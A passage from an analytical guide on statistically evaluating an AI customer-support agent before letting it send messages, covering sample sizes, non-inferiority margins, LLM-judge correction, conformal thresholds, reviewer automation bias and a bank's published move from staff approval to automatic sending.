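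Kaur recommends tests that safe and unsafe systems are likely to answer differently. In an invented example, an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. Passing that test once is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts that expose the fault once in a thousand tries. For the retailer, such tests could involve duplicate accounts, shared addresses and customers with the same name. They would show whether the agent can confuse two customers, but not how often it will in live use. To prevent leaks, the retailer also needs a technical barrier, such as a tool that returns only the records of the customer who is writing.

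The list of severe errors may also be incomplete. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely the next case is to reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. It builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If ten kinds of fault each appeared once in 2,000 drafts, the chance that the next draft contains a new kind is about 0.5%.

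Their main test used 5,001 sessions with coding agents and counted 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind had fallen below 10%. When an LLM judge did most of the labelling and people checked a share of its verdicts, human labels fell to 896 but sessions rose to 8,943. Delivery questions vary much less than programming tasks, so the retailer should need fewer cases.

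### Testing whether the agent is worse than staff

For ordinary quality, a non-inferiority test checks whether the agent is worse than staff by more than a set margin. Medical researchers use it for treatments that are cheaper or have fewer side effects than the standard one. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* defines the margin as the largest acceptable loss of efficacy. The test assumes that the agent is worse by more than the margin, and the agent passes only if the data make that implausible.

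The 500 returns pairs in the previous section show why the retailer can't just look for a significant difference. The agent wrote an acceptable message in 91% of cases and staff in 93%. The two-point gap could be chance, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference. But the data are also compatible with the agent being 4.5 points worse than staff, so it fails a test with a margin of two points.

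The retailer can calculate in advance how many cases it needs. Suppose 92% of staff replies are acceptable, the agent is really just as good, and the margin is two points. The retailer accepts a 5% chance of passing an agent that is exactly two points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is equal to staff. Those choices correspond to the standard values 1.645 and 0.842. If the agent and staff answer different cases, the number needed in each group is

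n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.02² ≈ 2,275

In a shadow run, both answer the same case. The cases where both succeed or both fail then say nothing about which is better, so only the share of pairs that disagree matters. If exactly one of the two messages is acceptable in one pair out of ten, the number of pairs is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,550

Pairing therefore reduces the number of messages to score from about 4,550 to 3,100, and the cost from about $13,700 to $9,300 at $3 per message. The saving shrinks if pairs disagree more often. Of the 500 returns pairs, 12% disagreed, and at that rate the evaluation would require about 1,850 pairs.

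Software for planning medical trials gives similar results. The documentation of *artbin*, a program for calculating sample sizes, has an example with 90% success in both groups and a five-point margin, for which the program calculates 457 cases per group. The simple formula gives 445 because it estimates chance variation slightly differently.

Suppose the retailer scores 1,550 returns pairs, and in 155 of them only one of the two replies is acceptable. If the acceptable reply is the agent's draft in 75 of those pairs and the employee's in 80, the agent is 0.3 points worse and could plausibly be up to 1.6 points worse, so it passes. If the split is 70 to 85, the agent could plausibly be up to 2.3 points worse, so it fails.

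With an 80% chance of passing, one in five agents that are as good as staff will fail by bad luck. Reducing that to one in ten takes about 2,140 pairs. An agent that is truly one point worse than staff is still within the margin, but the retailer would need about 6,200 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that it is.

A margin of two points is reasonable for returns but too wide for delivery questions. If staff send a wrong date in 1% of replies, an agent that does so in nearly 3% could pass, nearly tripling the number of customers given a wrong date. With a margin of half a point and 1.5% of pairs disagreeing, the retailer needs about 3,700 pairs, and a two-week run provides 4,200. *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials* warns that the number of cases required can also depend on whether the margin is stated as a difference or a ratio.

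### Correcting for an LLM judge's mistakes

Paying people to score thousands of messages is expensive, so the retailer may want to use an LLM judge and correct for its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from the study of medical screening tests. If the judge passes a share r of all drafts, passes a share g of the good ones and catches a share b of the bad ones, the true share of good drafts is

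(r + b − 1) / (g + b − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 85% of returns drafts. People check its verdicts and find that it passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. The corrected estimate of the share of drafts that are good is (0.85 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 92%.

This figure is very uncertain because g and b are estimates. If people checked 100 good and 100 bad drafts, and the judge scored 2,300 drafts in total, the 95% margin of error would be more than nine points. Checking 1,000 good drafts instead of 100 would reduce it to about four points. But if people scored 1,100 drafts chosen at random and the retailer ignored the judge, the margin of error would be only 1.6 points. A judge this inaccurate is therefore not worth using for the final decision. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction beats human scoring alone, which is more likely with a more accurate judge.

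The retailer also has to measure the judge's accuracy separately for the agent's drafts and for staff replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of accuracy figures for two systems can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose the judge is biased toward the agent's style and passes 95% of its good drafts but only 85% of good staff replies. If the retailer uses the average of 90% for both, it will estimate that 97.5% of the agent's drafts are good when 90% are, and that 84% of staff replies are good when 92% are.

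Human scoring errors cause a different problem in a non-inferiority test, because they make it easier for a worse agent to pass. If scorers catch 80% of wrong messages and pass 98% of good ones, for staff and agent alike, they will measure a true gap of two points as 1.56 points. The retailer can compensate by reducing the margin to 1.56 points.

### Choosing a score threshold

An agent that isn't good enough to send every draft in a category may still be good enough to send those with a high confidence score. Raising the score threshold reduces the share of drafts the agent sends and usually lowers the error rate among those it does send. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that the research on this trade-off concerned single-step tasks, so it may not carry over directly to agents.

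The table gives invented results for 1,000 returns drafts, 90 of which are wrong.

| Threshold | Drafts sent (coverage) | Wrong drafts sent | Error rate among drafts sent | Error rate among drafts added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 (30%) | 3 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 500 (50%) | 10 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 700 (70%) | 28 | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.70 | 850 (85%) | 51 | 6.0% | 15.3% |
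| None | 1,000 (100%) | 90 | 9.0% | 26.0% |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to lower the threshold. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the average error rate only to 4%, but 9% of the extra 200 replies are wrong. If a wrong returns reply costs $20, a $1 review is worthwhile once more than about 7% of drafts are wrong. On that calculation, the retailer should send drafts above 0.90 and have staff review those between 0.80 and 0.90.

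Suppose the retailer wants at most 2% of the replies it sends automatically to be wrong, and chooses 0.90 because it was the lowest threshold that met this target in the first sample. In a second sample of 1,000 drafts, 510 score above 0.90 and 15 of those (2.9%) are wrong, even though the agent hasn't changed. Choosing a threshold this way favours one that had fewer errors in the first sample by chance, and the effect grows as the retailer tries more thresholds. The retailer therefore needs one sample to choose the threshold and another to test it.

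The test sample also has to be large enough. Ten wrong drafts out of 500 give a 95% upper bound of about 3.4% on the error rate, so they wouldn't show a rate below 2% even if the retailer had fixed the threshold in advance. With a threshold of 0.95, six wrong drafts out of 600 would be just enough to show a rate below 2%. The agent would need 12 days to write the roughly 2,000 drafts that produce 600 above that threshold, but people would need to score only the 600. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test about 60% of the time.

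To test several thresholds on the same sample, the retailer can use a method called Learn-Then-Test. In one version, the retailer tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first that fails. It may then use the last one that passed. *CARE* (2026), which checks AI summaries of medical documents, uses this version to limit omissions and conformal risk control to limit invented statements.

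### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control chooses the threshold by a formula and limits the average loss on the next case, however accurate the scores are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved the guarantee for losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter. For the retailer, the loss is 1 if the agent sends a wrong draft and 0 otherwise. With n scored drafts and a limit α, the formula picks the lowest threshold for which

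(wrong drafts sent + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst result on the next case. With 1,000 drafts and a limit of 3%, a threshold of 0.80 qualifies because 29 / 1,001 is 2.9%, but a threshold of 0.70 doesn't. With a limit of 1%, even 0.90 narrowly fails because 11 / 1,001 is 1.1%.

The guarantee covers the share of all drafts that are both wrong and sent. At a threshold of 0.80, that share is 2.8%, but 4% of the customers who get an automatic reply get a wrong one. The retailer probably cares more about the 4%, which the standard guarantee doesn't cover. A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among the remaining drafts if most of the drafts it removes are right.

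*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a looser guarantee for the error rate among sent drafts. It adds an amount to the limit that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is left out of the sample. With 1,000 drafts, a 2% limit and an expected shift of five places in the score ranking, the guaranteed limit rises to about 3%.

Both guarantees hold only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the standard guarantee averages over the samples a company might have drawn, as well as over the next case. The retailer has only one sample, and the threshold it picks may lead to an error rate above the limit. In a test on finding tumours in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.9%, but results typically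 varied by about a percentage point, so many were above 10%. A retailer that wants to be 95% sure that its own threshold meets the limit should use a separate test sample or Learn-Then-Test.

The guarantees also assume that the order of the cases does not matter, so the next case could just as well have been in the sample. This assumption fails if customers start asking different questions.

### Mistakes that make the evidence look stronger

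The rule of three bounds the error rate only for the mix of cases a company sampled. If the retailer draws 3,000 drafts in proportion to its message volumes and finds no severe error, the bound is 1 in 1,000 for its messages overall. But only 150 of those drafts are complaints, so the bound for complaints is 2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule separately to age and gender subgroups, and the retailer should do the same for message categories.

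Repeated testing is harder to avoid. Suppose the agent makes severe errors in 1% of drafts, and the retailer requires 300 clean drafts in a row. Each time the retailer finds an error, it fixes something that doesn't affect the overall rate and starts again. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and most end early. After 14 attempts, or about 1,300 drafts, the agent is more likely than not to have passed. The retailer can prevent this by making each attempt stricter than the last, so that the chances of a lucky pass add up to no more than 5% across all attempts. The first attempt would need about 370 clean drafts and the second about 440.

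Stopping as soon as the figures look good has a similar effect. If the retailer checks the non-inferiority result five times during the run and stops at the first pass, an agent that is exactly two points worse passes about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

Li and colleagues designed their method so that testers can look at the result after every case. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that failures are still common. The retailer can use the same idea to test whether its rate of severe errors is below 1%. It starts with $1 of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1.005 after each clean draft and by 0.505 after each severe error. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the retailer can stop as soon as it gets there. That takes about 600 drafts if all are clean, or about 740 if one has a severe error. A plan with a fixed sample size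 needs only 299 or 473, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of drafts needed when there are no severe errors.

Similar cases also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases. If a warehouse delay prompts 200 customers to ask the same question, the agent will probably get them all right or all wrong. Suppose 300 drafts come in groups of ten about the same event, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. A standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent drafts and raises the bound from 1% to about 5.5%. Instead of applying this correction, the retailer can score one draft per event or conversation. Published safety results can have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* found that one of OpenAI's results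 came from repeated attempts at a single task.

Testing the agent in a quiet month underestimates its error rate in a busy one. Suppose 50 of the 500 returns drafts above the 0.90 threshold concern disputes, and five of those are wrong, as are five of the other 450. If disputes rise from 10% to 30% of these drafts in January, the error rate rises from 2% to 3.8%, even though the agent is just as accurate on each kind of case. The retailer knows last January's mix from its records, so it can give disputes more weight when it chooses the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such weighting preserves their guarantee if the change in the mix is known. Weighting can't help with cases missing from the sample, such as returns of unwanted gifts by people who never placed an order.

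### Who should set the margin

Even medical researchers often don't justify their margins. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% stated a margin but only 45% justified it. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found margins of 0.5 to 37 percentage points (median 8) in the 58 trials that used a difference in percentages. Two points is strict by that standard, but the trials measured very different outcomes, so the comparison is little help in deciding what customers should accept.

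*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice, and that researchers can find it by asking clinicians and patients. The retailer could similarly ask experienced support staff and customers whether 100 more wrong replies about returns a month, which a two-point margin allows, would be acceptable.

The finance department would probably accept far more. If each automatic reply saves two minutes of staff time, the agent saves up to $10,000 a month on returns. At $20 per wrong reply, it would still break even with 500 more wrong replies a month, a margin of ten points. In medicine, a patient who accepts a slightly less effective drug may also get fewer side effects. Here, the retailer keeps the savings while customers bear much of the harm, although they gain something if replies arrive faster. The person who sets the margin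 should therefore be responsible for customer service, rather than for the agent's budget or development.

### Match staff or beat them

The argument for requiring an agent only to match staff is that customers would be no worse off than they are today. A stricter standard would also keep the retailer paying for manual replies that are no better. If the agent is exactly as good as staff, it has a 95% chance of failing a test that requires it to be better, however many pairs the retailer scores. The stricter standard doesn't necessarily take more data. According to the paper on superiority and non-inferiority, both tests need about the same number of cases for a difference of the same size. If the agent is truly two points better than staff, the retailer would need about 1,550 pairs to show that it is better at all.

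One reason to require the agent to outperform staff is that it can do more harm at the same error rate. An agent may repeat one wrong answer in thousands of messages, and Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Staff may also be a poor standard. If overworked employees write acceptable replies in only 80% of cases, an agent that matches them will still send unacceptable replies in one case out of five.

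For ordinary errors, matching the staff's error rate is a sensible standard as long as the retailer also sets a minimum, such as 90% acceptable replies. For severe errors, the retailer should base the limit on what customers can tolerate, even if its own staff exceed that limit.

The retailer also has to keep comparing new versions with the original human baseline. If each version is allowed to be up to two points worse than the one before, five updates could all pass and still leave the agent ten points worse than staff.

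## From staff approval to automatic sending

After a shadow run, the usual next step is to have staff approve messages before they are sent, which should stop wrong ones from reaching customers. This also produces a record of which drafts staff accepted. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the agent no longer needs staff approval, because staff who check carelessly accept more drafts and let more wrong messages through.

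### What the reviewer sees and chooses

The simplest approval screen has two buttons, allow and deny. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, also describes products that let the reviewer edit the proposed action or attach comments. Two buttons are too few for messages, because a reviewer who finds one wrong date in a good draft has to discard the whole reply or send it with the error. The retailer should let staff accept, edit or reject each draft, and ask for a reason when they reject one.

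Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effect, so the user couldn't judge it. In 80, the user had switched approval off, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often approval works.

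A reviewer can't check the draft "your parcel will arrive on Thursday" without the tracking record, just as they can't judge a command without seeing its effect. The retailer should show the customer's message and the relevant records beside the draft, and link each date, amount and promise to the entry that supports it. The screen should also list what the agent has already done on the account, so the reviewer can tell whether a refund mentioned in the draft has gone through.

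### How long approval takes

The earlier estimate of 333 hours a month for approving all 20,000 replies holds only if staff accept every draft unchanged. Suppose accepting a draft takes one minute, editing it takes two, and rejecting it takes three. Rejecting takes longest because the employee reads the draft and then spends two minutes writing a reply, as they would have without the agent.

| Accepted | Edited | Rejected | Average time per reply | Hours a month |
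|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 minutes | 333 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.3 minutes | 433 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.7 minutes | 567 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 minutes | 667 |

Writing every reply without the agent also takes 667 hours, so in the last row approval saves nothing.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit those they used, and did not consistently save time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so staff had more to read. Questions about parcels are easier to answer than questions about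 symptoms, so the retailer should get better results. It can still avoid some of the extra reading by having the agent draft only when the customer needs an answer.

### What suggested replies do to support work

Two large studies measured what happens when support staff get suggested replies that they are free to ignore. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support employees who answered technical questions for a business-software company. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare employees who had it with those who didn't yet. Employees with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour, while the share of problems they resolved and customers' satisfaction barely changed.

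The gains varied widely with skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the least skilled fifth of employees resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly. Employees who had used the tool also kept some of their gains when an outage made it unavailable, which suggests that they had learned from it.

Staff followed 38% of the suggestions on average. That share rose over time, even among the best employees, although the suggestions were making their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool may distract these employees, or that following a suggestion is less tiring than writing something better. A rising acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the suggestions have improved.

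*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of 5,940 employees with less than a year's service had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. These employees' customers gave slightly higher ratings, but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

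On average, employees sent a suggestion unedited in 21.9% of their chats and edited one in 7.0%. Unedited sending rose steadily during the trial, while editing stayed level. Ni and colleagues attribute the growth in use to familiarity, and found no drop in typing time that would suggest less effort. But the same pattern would appear if employees had begun to check suggestions less, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from usage figures alone.

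The assistant also harmed the work of the best employees. Among the fifth of employees with the highest earlier ratings, access to it lowered ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. These employees used the assistant least. When they did use it, they spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly, which probably explains the decline better than blind trust in the suggestions. The retailer should check how the assistant affects its best complaint handlers separately before requiring them to start every reply from a draft.

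### Whether reviewers catch errors

Staff in these two studies could ignore the tool, but staff who approve messages before they are sent have to find its mistakes. Automation bias makes those mistakes harder to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors, following wrong advice and missing a problem because the software didn't flag it.

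The experiment closest to approving customer messages took place in medicine. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending". According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Only about 30% therefore corrected a typical error, compared with the 70% that the retailer assumes for its own reviewers.

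At a 30% catch rate, reviewing a reply to a complaint prevents an average loss of $2.40 instead of $5.60. That still justifies a one-minute check at $1, but not a five-minute check at $5. Of the 20 wrong replies to complaints each month, 14 would reach customers instead of six. Automatic sending would let all 20 through, so the retailer would have to improve the review rather than remove it.

Reviewers find some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of company emissions. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand a rule to spot. The equivalent in customer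 messages is a refund that the policy doesn't allow, which is also the more expensive kind of mistake.

A run of good suggestions may make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. By contrast, Beck and colleagues found no difference between participants whose first three suggestions were all correct and those whose first three were all wrong. A retailer's staff would see hundreds of good drafts between errors, many more than participants saw in either experiment.

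Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the result. Support staff know their work, but so did Biro's physicians, although they were in a simulation where no patient could be harmed. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers who know that most notes contain an error have good reason to look for one. By contrast, an employee at the retailer who approved one delivery draft a minute would see a real error about once every three hours.

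*For the record* also notes that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. A reply that correctly explains how to return a coat but doesn't mention that the deadline is tomorrow looks complete.

Most of the evidence on approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many, comes from user and vendor reports. In interviews and a survey described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that time pressure, fatigue or too much information had led them to stop reviewing what their agents did. The paper concludes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.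 None of this shows how many drafts an hour a support employee can check before the catch rate falls, so the retailer has to measure that itself.

### Measuring and improving the check

If staff approve drafts as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends collecting evidence that approval works, including how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject drafts. It also describes "habituation testing", in which the company shows reviewers harmless but materially wrong proposals and uses software to stop those proposals from taking effect.

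The retailer's staff approve 4,000 billing and complaint replies a month, so it could plant 80 wrong drafts in their queue. If staff catch 56 of them, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 80%. With five reviewers, each would see only 16 planted drafts. For a reviewer who caught 11, the interval would be about 41% to 89%, so the retailer would need several months of results to judge an individual. The software has to discard every planted draft, even if the reviewer approves it, and then return the case to the queue with the agent's real draft so that the customer gets an answer.

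The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter. If Beck and colleagues' figures applied to the retailer, a test that planted only wrong digits would give a catch rate of 82%, but staff would catch only 31% of improper promises. Planting also makes errors more common in the queue and may make staff more alert. That protects customers, but the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without the test.

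Approval times are less informative. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether they judged it correctly or not. An employee who approves a complaint reply in three seconds can't have checked it, but one who takes a minute may still have missed an error.

Asking staff to give a reason for rejecting a message can lead them to approve more messages with errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to correct any figure they marked as wrong rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. When staff approve messages before sending, however, a missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary rejection, so the retailer should let them give a reason with one click. It could also make approval take some effort, for example by having the reviewer click the record that supports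 a promised refund, although the experiment didn't test this.

The retailer could also apply Ghanem's requirement that reviewers form their own view first. For a complaint, the reviewer would choose between an apology, a voucher, a refund and a refusal before seeing the agent's draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells before seeing an AI's advice. They then abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and used the advice to correct a mistake in 29. The 7% looks much better than the radiologists' results partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

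Having reviewers decide on a reply before they see the agent's draft takes time, so the retailer should reserve it for billing and complaints. It shouldn't expect much from having the agent explain its drafts. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out. A link to the tracking record makes checking easier than a paragraph about why the agent is confident, which adds claims the reviewer has to take on trust.

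The choice of reviewers also matters. Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and that offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference. The employees who lobbied for the agent may therefore be the wrong people to approve its messages.

### How T-Tech moved from approval to automatic sending

T-Tech, whose system handles a bank's support chats in Russian, has published the most detailed account of this transition. In it, Borovkov and colleagues describe three stages.

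In the first stage, called logging, software records the chat and the employee's screen and actions, including every click. A fairly small language model then learns to predict the next action from the latest 30 messages and the screen. On historical cases, its prediction matched the employee's action 65% of the time, including details such as which button to click. The best general-purpose model tested, which had instructions but no training on these records, matched 33% of the time.

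In the second stage, the model carries out harmless steps, such as opening a screen, by itself. It needs an employee's approval before a critical action, such as sending a message or ending a conversation. If the employee rejects the suggested action, they work by hand until the next critical action, when the model takes over again. Over one week, staff accepted most suggestions except those for messages.

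| Suggested action | Accepted by staff |
|---|---|
| Transfer the chat | 91.7% |
| Click a control | 86.7% |
| Close the chat | 84.8% |
| Send a free-text message | 50.8% |

Borovkov and colleagues attribute the gap to free text being more sensitive to tone, wording and policy. To find out why staff rejected suggestions, they divided 9,370 rejections from four days into seven groups, based on what the model had proposed and what the employee did instead. Annotators read 100 cases from each group, and the team extrapolated the results to the full set.

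| Cause of rejection | Share | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% | Opening the wrong procedure, closing too early, answering only one of several questions |
| Acceptable but rejected | 37.2% | The employee softened the wording or made an optional check first |
| Limits of the environment | 6.9% | The customer sent a picture the model couldn't read, or the case needed a phone call |
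| Other | 12.7% | Rare patterns |

The shares come from 700 cases, so chance could move the larger ones by about four percentage points either way. Borovkov and colleagues also estimate that up to 26% of rejections may have resulted from how the system assembled and shortened the case history, which could leave out messages the model needed.

In 3,944 rejections (42%), the model proposed writing to the customer and the employee did something else, such as carrying out a step in a procedure. In another 2,558 (27%), both wrote to the customer, but the employee changed or replaced the text. Staff therefore disagreed with the model more often about whether to write at that moment than about what to write. A reviewer who sees the text but not the state of the case can easily approve a well-written message that should not have been sent yet.

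Borovkov and colleagues recommend replacing a bare rejection with graded answers or standard reasons. For the retailer, four buttons would be enough: the draft gets a fact or policy wrong; the agent should have asked, acted or handed over first; the answer depends on something missing from the record; or the draft is fine but the employee prefers other wording. The first three count against the agent, because the customer would have received a wrong or premature message.

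The third stage adds a second model, the critic, which T-Tech trains on the accepted and rejected suggestions. The critic estimates the probability that an employee would accept a proposed critical action. If the probability passes a threshold, the system carries out the action; otherwise, an employee takes over. In an offline test, the critic's precision was 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the first model's own confidence. Precision normally means the share of approved actions that were right. By that definition, staff would have rejected about one in four of the actions the critic approved. But the F1 scores listed with these figures, which combine precision and recall, don't quite match the usual formula, so the published figures may be averages over approvals and refusals.

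T-Tech sets the threshold to meet a precision target, such as 90%, on data the critic hasn't seen, then adjusts it in live use. Borovkov and colleagues don't report the precision the live system reached. If a company met a 90% target for messages, staff would have rejected up to one in ten of those sent automatically. Even if 37% of those rejections were only a matter of preference, up to about 6% of the messages would have had a real problem.

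T-Tech introduces automatic execution in two steps. At first, the system carries out whatever the critic approves, and an employee reviews only the closing of the session, repairing any earlier mistakes before closing it. The employee can correct a wrong entry in the bank's software this way, but by then the customer has already read any wrong message. In the second step, the system can also close sessions without an employee. T-Tech trains separate models for each group of similar issues and keeps groups with too few examples at the approval stage.

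### The trials and two problems in the paper

T-Tech randomly assigned customers to automatic execution or one of three other arrangements. It measured how long staff actively worked on each customer's case, counting fully automated sessions as zero.

| Compared with | Customers per group | Days | Staff time per customer | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working alone | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 to 139.15 seconds | −39% |
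| An older scripted chatbot, with staff as backup | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 to 104.72 seconds | −16% |
| The same system with mandatory approval of the final step | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 to 150.13 seconds | −25% |

The 45% of sessions that the system completed without an employee include those that timed out while it waited for the customer to reply. If the customer wrote later, that counted as a new session. Some of these customers had presumably got what they needed, and others may have given up. The second trial also illustrates that savings are smaller for a company that already has a decent chatbot.

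The 25% saving reported for the third trial doesn't match the listed times. Automatic execution saved 37.53 seconds per customer, which is 20% of the original 187.66 seconds and 25% of the new, shorter time. The percentages for the other two trials use the original time. The third trial's confidence interval, 23% to 28%, excludes 20%, so it seems to be based on the new time too, unless the listed times are wrong.

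The other problem matters more for permission to send: the paper gives two conflicting accounts of who approves messages. In the description of the method, sending a message is a critical action, which the system carries out automatically once the critic approves it. But in the ethics statement, Borovkov and colleagues write that high-risk actions "such as sending messages" require explicit human approval. Both can't be true of the same stage unless the 45% of sessions that ended without an employee also ended without any message to the customer, which is hard to believe of a support chat. The ethics statement may describe the approval stage, or a policy that applied only to some messages. The paper doesn't report how many messages went out without human approval, so other companies can't cite it as proof that a 75%-precise critic is good enough to send them.

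The evidence on quality comes from trained evaluators, who scored samples of 400 chats a day blind, giving each chat a score out of 100 on the form the company uses to assess its employees. The form deducts points according to severity and distinguishes misinformation that has critical consequences from misinformation that doesn't. Borovkov and colleagues describe the staffing in two ways, as four evaluators for the daily sample and as twelve, with three scoring each chat. When three people scored the same chat, their agreement was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

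None of the trials found a statistically significant difference in quality, but the paper gives neither the average scores nor the largest decline that would be acceptable. An average score can also hide serious errors. If automation added critical misinformation to one conversation in 100, and each of those conversations scored 0 instead of 90, the average would fall by only 0.9 points. With 2,800 chats from each group over a week, and scores that vary as much as T-Tech assumed, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by about 1.6 points. T-Tech could have used its form to count cases of critical misinformation separately, and that count would be more useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent send messages.

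### What an acceptance rate measures

An acceptance rate depends on how carefully staff read the drafts, as well as on the drafts' quality and staff's taste. Suppose the retailer's agent writes 1,000 draft replies about returns, and 90 are wrong. In the first month, staff catch 70% of the wrong drafts and also reject 150 acceptable ones because they prefer their own wording. Six months later, the agent is exactly as good, but staff are tired of the queue. They catch only 30% of the wrong drafts and reject only 50 acceptable ones.

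| | First month | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts written | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 27 | 63 |
| Acceptable drafts accepted | 760 | 860 |
| Acceptance rate | 79% | 92% |
| Error rate among accepted drafts | 3.4% | 6.8% |

A manager who saw only the acceptance rate would conclude that the agent had improved and was nearly ready to work alone, even though more than twice as many customers were getting wrong replies. If the retailer then stopped requiring staff approval, all 90 would go out.

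A low acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because staff reject some acceptable suggestions. T-Tech's staff accepted 50.8% of suggested messages. Across suggestions of all kinds, 37.2% of the rejected ones were acceptable. If the same was true of messages, and every accepted message was right, about 69% of the messages were fit to send. The true share could be lower, because staff probably accepted some wrong messages, or higher, because staff may reject messages over wording more often than they reject suggested clicks.

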